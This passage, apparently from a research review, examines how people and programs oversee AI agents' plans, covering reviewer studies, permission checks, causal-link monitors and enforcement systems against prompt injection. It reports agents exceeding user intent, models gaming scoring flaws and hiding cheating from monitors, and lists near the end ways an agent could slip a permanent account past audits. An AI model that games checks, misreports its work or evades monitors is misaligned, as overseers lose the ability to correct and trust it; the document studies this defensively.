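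When people explained why they had accepted wrong answers, they most often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A chain of causal links could likewise lead reviewers to accept a harmful step by making it look well supported.

The flowchart's arrows showed only which action came next, so we can infer little from its poor result about causal links, which show what one step supplies to another. The specification is closer to a causal check because it starts from what the goal requires, but it doesn't connect those requirements to one another.

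In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the ordinary display and linked each requirement to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new people judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
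| Confidence when missing one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements with the new interface came from people rejecting fewer right answers. The new interface also saved time, but people who missed an error felt surer of themselves when using it. With so few judgements, the true effects could be much larger or smaller.

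The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Causal links that an agent states carry the same risk, unlike links computed from an action model.

### Approving single commands

A much larger experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), tested whether people notice a dangerous command. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The automated check that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

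Human review would have added almost nothing to the automated check. The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that people stop reading routine prompts, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also sells the product and was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. The comparison gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check.

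Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written when the feature was new, reports that the feature's check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

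Some of this should apply to plans. Fatigue may be less of a problem, because a plan usually needs one approval instead of dozens. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This shows that people engage more with plans than with prompts, but it doesn't measure how many flawed plans they catch, because people also reject plans when they want a different design or a smaller change.

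The experiment also couldn't test the main thing causal links might help with, which is catching dangerous steps that look ordinary on their own. The planted command was obviously dangerous. Creating an admin account, by contrast, is normal in a job that sets up accounts but suspicious in one that frees disk space. Someone who approves commands one at a time may have no reason to compare each one with the goal and the other steps.

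Anthropic's check on agents' actions uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the tools' results. When Anthropic included them, the check did worse on the actions in which agents had overstepped. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. If the same holds for plans, computed links may help a reviewer more than the agent's explanation of each step.

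### Approving and editing plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested people on whole plans. Its 248 participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, booking flights and exchanging money. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

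After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome. Those who couldn't edit plans trusted 87 per cent of both the flawed plans and the correct ones. Their catch rate and false-alarm rate were therefore both about 13 per cent, so their answers contained no information about which plans were flawed.

That result is a little too harsh, because some of the flawed plans often worked:

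| Flawed plan | People who distrusted it | Correct results with no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 11–20% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3–10% | 44% |

Someone who trusted the credit card plan would usually have been right about the outcome, although the study counted that trust as a mistake. The currency plan is the clearest test because it never worked as written. The user asked for two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, which the agent turned into a single action. A reviewer could catch this only by remembering from the tutorial that each main step becomes one action. An action model records this kind of fact, and checking the plan's links would have shown that no step supplied the result of the missing transaction.

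Letting people edit the plans didn't help them judge which ones to trust. On a five-point quality scale, editing raised the currency plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, and 10 to 13 per cent of the edited versions gave the correct result. But editing also lowered the three correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Overseers who edit plans may damage good ones, so a program should check the plan again after every edit.

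The flaws in this study's plans were ordinary mistakes, not dangerous subgoals. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models. But a better model doesn't make its readers more careful, and faults in a more polished plan might be harder to notice.

### Arrows that show support

Two experiments used arrows closer in meaning to causal links, although both concerned reasoning rather than plans. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, showed 204 people a language model's reasoning about puzzles as either text or a graph. In the graph, an arrow meant that one statement supported another or counted against it. The text contained the same statements under headings, so the groups differed only in presentation. For each of 15 puzzles, people gave an answer, read the model's reasoning and could then change their answer. The model was wrong on five of the puzzles.

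On verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, people with the graph followed the model's wrong answers 14 percentage points less often. The difference was 20 points on hard puzzles, and there was no benefit on easy ones. On visual pattern puzzles, however, people with the graph corrected the model's errors 23 points less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that an abstract graph doesn't help someone who has to check details in a picture.

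This is the most encouraging result for causal links so far, because a plan for a server is more like the verbal puzzles. There are two reasons for caution. First, people who enjoy demanding thinking rejected more wrong answers with the graph, but they also tended to reject more right ones. Second, a wrong answer to a puzzle comes from a bad inference, whereas a plan can be dangerous even if every causal link in it is correct.

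People preferred the display that made them less accurate. Those who worked on verbal puzzles found the graph less satisfying and more tiring than text, even though it made them more accurate. Those who worked on visual puzzles liked the graph better but did worse with it. Anyone choosing a display for overseers based on a satisfaction survey could easily pick the less safe one.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students to check solutions to school mathematics problems. Students judged 73.5 per cent of solutions correctly with plain text, 80.6 per cent with step-by-step text and coloured variables, 82.5 per cent with a version that looked like computer code, and 85.6 per cent with a linked graph. The differences among the last three formats were not statistically significant. All three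 added colours and a summary of the problem, so the study doesn't show that the graph's links improved accuracy.

Another difficulty is that nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked them all wrong would have scored 90 per cent, better than any of the groups. But the students also had to say which step was wrong, and rejecting every solution would not have helped them do that. They located the error 66.1 per cent of the time with plain text and 85.2 per cent with the graph.

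### Automated reviewers

Models can review far more plans than people can, so researchers can test different formats on them cheaply. The nearest comparison comes from Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 records of what seven agents had done and asked it to judge whether each run was acceptable. In one version it read the raw log. In another it read a structured record, which paired each action with its result and listed the user's constraints separately. Averaged over the seven agents, its accuracy was:

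| Type of fault | Raw log | Structured record | Extracted facts and a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 59.9% | 65.3% | 76.2% |
| Broken user constraints | 66.2% | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Fabricated results | 65.4% | 73.9% | 93.7% |

The structured record helped the reviewer most with fabricated results, where accuracy rose for every agent. For broken constraints, accuracy rose by about one point on average but fell for three of the seven agents. The record had no causal links, so the reviewer still had to work out how one action affected another.

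The last column gives results for the full method. A language model answers small factual questions about the run, such as the total cost or the arrival date, and a solver then checks whether the facts satisfy the rules. In one example, an agent books a hotel for 15 March although the flight arrives on the 16th. The record shows both dates, but a reviewer has to connect them. The larger gains suggest that a program should make such connections instead of the reviewer. However, the correct labels came from a vote among three language models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself, so part of the gain may reflect agreement with those models rather than accuracy.

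*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar pattern for unsupported claims in text answers. A small model that compared pairs of statements caught 64 per cent of the faulty answers. When a program assembled the same model's comparisons into a graph and looked for patterns of faults, it caught 92.7 per cent. The graph was little use on summaries that paraphrased their source, where it flagged 96 per cent of the bad ones and 92 per cent of the good ones. Plans would have an equivalent problem if the action model gave one condition two names, because sound steps would then look unsupported.

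Models have also reviewed complete plans, but these studies did not compare formats. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 checked plans for household tasks. Almost everything it flagged was a real error, but it caught only 62 to 68 per cent of the errors. The highest catch rate for any pairing of reviewer and planner was 90 per cent. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a reviewer for robots' plans whose training labels come from three models. These models look for risks in single steps and for risks that arise between dependent parts of a plan, and causal links ought to help with the second kind.

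### Stepping in before an irreversible action

Catching a fault is useful only if the supervisor then responds effectively. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured whether five models did so when supervising other agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. The agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and the proposed action. It could allow the action or, once per run, replace it with another.

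To measure the effect of replacing an action, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment before that action. The agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from the original. The supervisor's contribution is the difference between the two success rates, since the agent might have recovered without help. The test used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success.

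| Supervisor | Interventions in failing runs | Gain in success in failing runs | Interventions in succeeding runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

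Every supervisor looks close to perfect when judged by its interventions alone, but none raised the success rate by even half. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened on every failing run, but often early, telling the agent to read a document or look up an order. The agent could still make the same mistake later.

GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at explaining failures afterwards. When it saw a complete run and knew that the run had failed, its corrections raised success by 45.2 points on the same 62 runs. The other three supervisors that took both tests showed no significant difference. A test that asks reviewers to explain a known fault may therefore overstate how well they would prevent one.

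These were honest mistakes by small models, and nearly three quarters of the runs were failing, far more than an overseer should expect in ordinary use. The supervisors also did not see a plan. An overseer with a plan can remove a bad step before the agent acts, which avoids the problem of timing, but still has to choose the right correction. In the server plan, that means removing the account step and keeping the token.

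### A test of causal links

The missing experiment could borrow from all of these studies. Two groups of reviewers would see the user's goal, the agent's steps, and the preconditions and effects of each step. One of these groups would also see arrows from each step to the steps that rely on its effects. The arrows follow from the preconditions and effects, so both groups would have the same information, but the group without arrows would have to connect the steps itself. A third group could see the agent's list of steps with the agent's free-text reasons, which is closer to what reviewers get today.

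The planted dangers should include some that the arrows reveal and some that they don't:

| Planted danger | What the arrows show |
|---|---|
| A permanent account that no step uses | No arrow leaves the step |
| A permanent account that also supplies the token for the restart | An arrow to the restart, so the account looks useful |
| One step that turns the audit log off and another that turns it on again | A chain of arrows to the goal |
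| An installer that creates an account the action model omits | Nothing unusual |

The sound plans should also include some steps whose results no later step uses, such as posting a progress message. Otherwise, reviewers could learn to reject any plan with an unused step, and the experiment would test only whether they can spot a missing arrow. A program can already find such steps, so one more group should see the plan without arrows but with an automatic warning about each unsupported step. If that group did as well as the group with the full graph, the warning would be the better tool, because it takes less time to read.

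Reviewers would either approve each plan or reject it and name the step they objected to. A danger would count as caught only if they named the right step. The researchers would also record the false-alarm rate, the time per plan and the reviewers' confidence, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a display can make people faster and leave them more confident in their mistakes.

Researchers know which dangers they planted, but they also have to check that the sound plans are sound. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on harmless requests with risky consequences, offers a way to do this. GPT-5.6 Sol used a written safety rubric for each task to judge 300 runs, and agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90 per cent of the time. The reviewers agreed with one another 93.3 per cent of the time. A model could check the plans first, but people should settle the doubtful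 cases before the experiment begins.

### How many judgements it would take

Suppose that reviewers catch 40 per cent of the dangerous plans without arrows, about the flowchart's catch rate, and that the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. With catch rates p₁ and p₂, and p̄ for their average, each group needs

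n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

judgements of dangerous plans. Here p̄ is 0.5, the expression in square brackets comes to about 1.97, and its square divided by 0.04 is 96.9. Each group therefore needs 97 judgements. With 24 per group, the number of wrong answers that people judged with each interface in the last Magentic-UI study, the chance of detecting such a rise would be only about 28 per cent.

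The number depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Change to detect | Judgements per group |
|---|---|
| Catch rate from 40% to 60% | 97 |
| Catch rate from 40% to 50% | 388 |
| Catch rate from 15% to 25% | 250 |
| False-alarm rate from 10% to 20% | 199 |

The last row means that the experiment needs about twice as many judgements of sound plans as of dangerous ones to detect a doubling of false alarms. Dangerous plans should be rare in the experiment anyway, because frequent ones would make reviewers more alert than they would be at work.

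The formula also assumes that judgements are independent. A reviewer who is careful with one plan tends to be careful with the others, so four judgements from one reviewer contain less information than one each from four reviewers. If each reviewer judges m dangerous plans and the correlation between those judgements is ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four plans per reviewer and a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 156 judgements instead of 97, and therefore 39 reviewers.

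A simpler design would have 97 people in each group review ten plans each, only one of them dangerous. At just under four minutes per plan, the average in the last Magentic-UI study, a session would last about 38 minutes. The two main groups would need 194 people in total, slightly fewer than took part in *Graphionale*. Each group would produce 873 judgements of sound plans, which is enough to detect a doubling of false alarms even after a generous allowance for correlation. The researchers should vary the dangerous plans from person to person, because 97 judgements of the same plan would show only how easily people spot that one danger. They should also vary when the dangerous plan appears, since Anthropic's testers became less attentive over time.

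A single session can't measure how reviewers change over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automated systems erodes the skills a reviewer needs, and that approving a steady stream of requests teaches people to stop reading them. Reviewers might likewise come to rely on the arrows and stop looking for dangers the arrows don't show. Repeating the experiment with the same people after a month of ordinary use would test this, especially if the second round included more dangers that are missing from the action model.

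## Checking that the agent carries out the plan it showed

Even if a reviewer catches every danger in a plan, the run may not match it. While the agent works, other people may change the server, tools may fail, or the agent may depart from the plan. A monitor is a program that watches the run and can pause it. It uses the plan's causal links to determine which conditions to check.

### What to watch at each moment

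Suppose the overseer has approved the server plan with two corrections. The plan no longer includes the permanent admin account (a6), and archiving the logs (a3) now requires a stopped service. The agent has obtained its token and stopped the service. A causal link is live if its producer has run and its consumer has not, which leaves five live links covering three conditions:

| Condition | Produced by | Still needed by |
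|---|---|---|
| `user_access` | start | a3 archive logs |
| `admin_token` | a1 get admin token | a5 start service |
| `service_stopped` | a2 stop service | a3 archive logs, a4 delete logs, a5 start service |

The monitor can ignore `service_running` for now, because a2 has already used it and a5 will restore it. It must still check every protected condition throughout the run.

Now another user restarts the service. Three live links break, and the monitor pauses the agent before it archives anything. The agent could stop the service again and the rest of the plan would work, but the other user may have needed the service, so the monitor should ask a person before the agent undoes what someone else did.

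If the restart happens after the agent has archived the logs, stopping the service again is not enough. The archive is out of date, but `logs_archived` stays true, so the link to the deletion looks intact. A separate condition, `archive_current`, would solve this. Archiving would make it true, a restart by anyone would make it false, and deletion would require it to be true. The monitor would then require a new archive as well as a stopped service.

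A restart after the deletion does no harm, because both goal conditions already hold. A monitor that watches only links would still raise an alarm, because a5's precondition no longer holds.

### Monitoring a partial-order plan

Two older planners, SIPE and Prodigy, monitored causal links and tried to repair the plan or make a new one when a link broke. Muise, McIlraith and Beck, in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, describe a less strict test. A plan remains viable if the agent can reach the goal from the current state by carrying out the final part of at least one of the plan's possible orderings.

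Their program works backwards from the goal. If ψ is the set of conditions needed after step a, the set needed before it is

R[ψ, a] = (ψ \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

provided that a makes nothing in ψ false. For the server, the set needed at the end is {`disk_below_90`, `service_running`}. Before the restart it is {`disk_below_90`, `admin_token`, `service_stopped`}. When another user restarts the service after the deletion, the current state contains the first of these sets, so no steps remain and the agent can finish.

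The program stores all such sets in one decision diagram, which gives the next action for any state without listing every possible order. On five competition domains, Muise and colleagues found this approach 2 to 17 times faster than monitoring a fixed sequence and up to 2.5 times more robust. It also avoids needless interruptions. Fritz and McIlraith note in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* that systems usually abandoned a plan and started again when the world differed from the prediction, often unnecessarily. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) uses causal links to define opportunities during execution, and the other user's restart could be one such opportunity.

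An auditor should be more careful about letting the agent skip steps, because a shortened plan may reach the goal but omit a precaution. The monitor therefore has to recheck the protected conditions before the agent takes the shortcut.

Checks also take time and other resources. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) weighs these against how likely the condition is to fail and how much damage the failure would do. Checking whether a service is running takes a moment, but reading back a large archive may take minutes. The archive check should come just before the deletion, which would make any error permanent. The monitor also needs its own access to the server, because the agent may be mistaken about whether the service has stopped or may misreport it.

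### Live links or a list of actions

A simpler monitor would compare each action with the approved list. The two methods notice different things:

| Event | Comparing actions with the list | Watching live links |
|---|---|---|
| Another user restarts the service | Nothing unusual | Three broken links |
| The stop command reports success but the service keeps running | Nothing unusual | `service_stopped` never became true |
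| The agent runs an extra command to read disk use | Mismatch | Nothing unusual |
| The agent creates a permanent admin account | Mismatch | Nothing unusual |

Checking links alone would miss the account creation in the last row, because it breaks none of them. A practical monitor would let the agent read approved data freely, require every lasting change to match an approved step, and keep checking the live links.

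Some systems attach a test to each step. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes pass criteria, in Python or plain language, for every part of a task. If a result fails, the working agent retries up to three times by default before the planner revises the plan. On a set of hard programming problems, the system solved 40.5 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent for a similar system with a general-purpose checker. This comparison measures only task success. For an audit, the planner should not write the tests, and the tests would have to examine the server as well as each step's output, because an account-creation step could return a well-formed username without creating the account.

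### How closely agents follow their plans

Agents often depart from their plans for harmless reasons. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then carry them out in an ordinary agent loop. They counted a run as following its plan if every step that could be scored appeared in the right order, even with other actions in between.

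| Tasks | Runs that followed the plan, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 42–68% |

Agents followed longer plans much less often. On WebArena, Qwen3.6-35B followed 59 per cent of its plans with four or five steps and 5 per cent of those with more than ten. A monitor that required every step in order would stop between about a third and nearly nine tenths of runs. Because the test allows extra actions, it would still miss the permanent account.

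When Oota and colleagues gave each type of plan a program that enforced its structure, task success rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 per cent on software repair. Better adherence may not explain the whole gain, because in one type the agent carries out several candidate plans and keeps the best result. This type did best on the household tasks, but it would be a bad way to run jobs on a live server.

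Coding agents also depart from plans that someone else gives them. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which agents based on four models repaired software. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, fix it and validate the fix. Their compliance score combines three fractions:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^{1/3}

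Coverage is the share of planned phases that occurred, and order is the share that began in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds unplanned phases. An agent that only finds and fixes the code gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives a combined score of 0.63.

GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the fault on easy problems. Devstral-small followed the plan's phases in order but added others. When the plan placed fixing the code before reproducing the fault, Devstral-small often reproduced the fault first. Repeating the plan every five steps raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance and improved success across the models. Compliance was 13 per cent lower on a harder benchmark.

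This kind of score is useful for studying agents but unsuitable as an alarm. If the agent carried out all five approved server steps and then created the permanent account, coverage and order would be perfect and fidelity would be 5/6. Its compliance score would be 0.94, well above that of the agent that skipped two phases.

Agents can also fail at steps they are trying to carry out. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave GPT-5-nano human-checked plans for tasks on live websites. It completed every subgoal in 38.5 per cent of the plans and succeeded at 36.4 per cent of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page. GPT-5-nano is a small model, but the result shows why a monitor has to check the effects of actions, because a list of attempted actions would look complete even if many of them did nothing.

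Stopping an agent at the first sign of an error can be wasteful, because agents correct many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks. Agents recovered from 54.8 per cent of the desktop errors and 32.8 per cent of the web errors, typically within two or three steps, though one recovery took 78. Among runs with errors, agents completed 60.0 per cent of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0 per cent when they recovered from some, and 20.6 per cent when they recovered from none. Easier tasks may account for part of this difference.

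Recovery here means that the agent got past the error, even if the damage remains. A monitor can reasonably give an agent a few steps to find the right web page, but it should not wait to see whether the agent recovers from deleting the wrong files. Duan and colleagues also built a program that predicts which errors will persist. It caught between 59 and 75 per cent of those errors, depending on the agent's model, so it is not reliable enough for deciding when an irreversible step may proceed.

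### When the plan changes

An agent that can never change its plan will fail at many jobs. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent with a fixed plan may keep repeating a failed call when it should look up the current documentation and switch to another address. But a new plan can drift from the old one. When Aghzal and colleagues let agents replan once, they succeeded more often, but the share of plain-language steps with no counterpart in the human plan rose from 29 to 35 per cent. In PDDL plans, the share of human steps left out rose instead, from 2 to 15 per cent.

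Asking the overseer to read every revision would bring back the fatigue that frequent prompts cause. Instead, a program can compute the revised plan's links from the current state and compare them with those of the approved plan. It should ask for fresh approval only if the revised plan changes a condition that the approved plan did not, uses a new permission, or could affect a protected condition. The program has to compare effects as well as links, because `standing_admin` has no consumer and so appears in no link.

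| Revision | What is new | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Archive to another location on the approved list | Nothing outside the approval | Continue |
| Skip the restart because the service is already running | Nothing | Continue |
| Delete database backups to free more space | A different set of deleted files | Ask |
| Create a permanent account because the token has expired | A lasting permission | Ask |
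| Skip archiving because it is slow | A protected condition would fail | Ask |

The comparison works only if conditions name the objects involved. If the action model has a single condition `files_deleted`, deleting the backups looks the same as deleting the logs. Repeated actions need a separate rule, because a second payment may change only conditions that the first already changed. Reversing another person's change, such as stopping the service again after someone has restarted it, also needs a separate rule.

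*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats every change of subgoal as a request for authorization. The agent submits the new subgoal in a structured form, with evidence that the remaining actions stay within the approved task. A checker can allow the change, deny it, or report that it cannot decide. If the relevant state or policy has changed since the approval, the agent needs a new authorization.

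In the main example, an agent may select an unreviewed version of a program and may also direct users to the selected version, but it may not do both without a review. Both actions are on the list of permitted actions, so the checker has to know what has already happened, and it rejects a revised plan that leaves out the review. In 96 test cases, the system prevented every forbidden outcome in the 48 where the plan had drifted and completed all 48 harmless counterparts. These were structured cases with a complete list of relevant effects, so the result is little evidence of how well the system would work with an open shell.

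Few systems both reject a bad revision to a plan and find a good one. Among the enforcement systems covered by *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, most blocked the action, logged it or abandoned the task, and none produced a new section of the plan that met all the safety rules. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system for teams of agents that attempts this. When an agent's part of the job fails, the agent can only choose a reason from a fixed list, so it cannot slip instructions into its report. The planner then repairs the unfinished part with a fixed set of operations, and the new plan must satisfy the original policies.

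Kaer blocked 92.3 and 88.0 per cent of attacks with two versions of GPT-5.6, compared with 35.0 and 47.8 per cent for a system without defences. Kaer completed 64.3 and 65.7 per cent of harmless tasks, while an earlier defence with much less freedom to replan completed 54.3 and 34.3 per cent. Kaer does not protect against an agent that misuses a tool it is allowed to use, so an auditor still has to consider that risk.

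### Enforcing the approved plan in code

A program can also carry out the plan in place of the agent, so that the agent cannot add a call. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as emails and returns only values, such as an address. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore change a value but cannot add a step to the program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy at every tool call.

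This protects the plan from outsiders. It does not stop the planning model from writing the permanent account into the program, so someone still has to check the program first. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add such a check. Their system translates the program into a finite set of states and tests rules about whole runs. Two rules for the server might be:

AG ¬create_account

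A[¬delete_logs U archive_logs]

Under the first rule, no possible run may create an account. Under the second, the agent must archive the logs at some point and must not delete them before then. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of a run that breaks it, which the planner can use to revise the program.

CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in one test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose most of the rules in the test because CaMeL could not express them, so the comparison shows what the added check covers but doesn't measure how often it would help. Some rules depend on facts that are unavailable before the run, such as who can read a file, and CaMeL still has to check those during the run.

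Enforcement reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. On 97 harmless tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 49 with CaMeL and 51 with CaMeLoT. Both systems blocked 17 tasks even though there was no attack. There was no run without defences for comparison, and some failures came from poor plans. *Bounded Agents* (2026) includes such a comparison for another permission system. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same benchmark, enforcement lowered task performance by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approval for some of the blocked actions.

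Fixing the plan in advance has much greater drawbacks when the agent works on a computer screen, because the plan has to allow for windows, error messages and cookie notices that the planner has not seen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that plans for these tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Their agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models that could look at the screen before each action. An attacker could also use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent into a branch written for real ones. As with open orderings, someone who approves a branching plan accepts every branch.

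Better planning can reduce the burden on people. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that agents that tracked where information came from needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human interventions at the same rate of task completion. Checking is worth the effort for irreversible actions, but may not be for a job that only reads public pages.

### What the agent reports

An overseer who doesn't watch the run may rely on the agent's account of it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models could find important decisions that a coding agent had made on its own. In one test, they cut off each of 100 real sessions just before the user objected to a decision, and the reviewing model had to find that decision and the evidence for it.

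With the ordinary record, the models found at least one correct piece of evidence in 51 per cent of sessions on average. When a program grouped the same evidence by request, action and response, this rose to 56 per cent, so the models still found none in 44 per cent of sessions. Sun and colleagues also compared sessions by length for three of the models, and with the ordinary record the figure fell from 67 per cent for the shortest third to 42 per cent for the longest.

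They also added automatic reviews to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks with known problems. One review checked whether a change to the planned approach needed disclosure or approval. In one case, a fallback procedure changed how the experiment generated random numbers. In another, a test of an online service passed because it reused a stored answer and never contacted the service. Codex disclosed all five problems with the reviews and none without them. Five selected cases are not enough to estimate how often Codex leaves out such problems, but they show how an agent can finish a task without telling the user what they most need to know.

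### A tidy plan with another motive

A more serious objection is that a model can write a tidy plan that has little to do with why it acts. Tests of stated reasoning give this objection some support. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. They also trained a model in six settings where it could exploit a flaw in the scoring. It did so on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2 per cent of the time.

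Those models are old, and using a hint takes little reasoning, so a model can easily leave it out. A long and difficult job may force a model to write out more of its reasoning. The 2026 evidence from agents is less direct but supports the same conclusion. In 172 of the 725 recoveries that Duan and colleagues recorded, the agent neither acknowledged the error nor made an identifiable attempt to correct it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least closely, yet its success fell sharply when they removed the plan. The plan clearly influenced what the agent did, even though it didn't describe what the agent did.

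However, causal links computed from an action model do not depend on the agent's motive. Zhu and Wang's checker likewise gives no weight to the agent's free-text explanations. An overseer can therefore reject the permanent account without determining why the agent added it.

This answers the objection only for what the plan and the action model contain. An agent could pursue another aim after approval through calls outside the plan, which is why the monitor has to match lasting changes to approved steps. It could also use an effect that the action model omits, or pursue the aim through a choice the task leaves open, such as storing the archive where an outsider can read it. In that last case, every link would be correct, and only a condition such as `logs_outside_network` would reveal the problem. Motive still matters when someone decides whether to trust the agent with another job, and the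 links provide little evidence about motive.

### Training agents to write tidy plans

If developers reward plans that pass an audit, they may get agents that plan more safely, or agents that hide more of what they intend. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found both effects with written reasoning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat on the tests, and used a second model to read its reasoning and detect cheating. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, some of the cheating stopped, but with further training the model kept cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

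Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on causal links. Links leave less room for invention than free text, provided that a program computes them and the agent cannot edit the action model. But an agent under pressure to remove unsupported steps could still learn to:

- choose an account-creation step that also supplies a token, so that the account gains a consumer
- leave the account out of the plan and create it during the run
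- prefer tools whose descriptions omit the effect it wants

The removal test can expose the dual-purpose step, and a monitor can catch the unplanned call. Neither would catch the omitted effect.

The risk depends on what the training rewards. LLM-GRCR's training rewards valid plans with consistent links, which gives the model no particular reason to conceal a step. Penalising a model whenever an overseer objects to its plan is more dangerous, because the model can avoid the penalty by changing either its behaviour or what it shows. Developers could keep the overseer's checks out of the reward and use them only to evaluate the finished model. They could also test for concealment by training two copies of a model on jobs where creating a permanent account makes later tasks easier, and penalising only one copy for showing the account in its plans. If that copy's plans showed fewer accounts than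 the other's but it created just as many, the penalty would have taught it to hide them.
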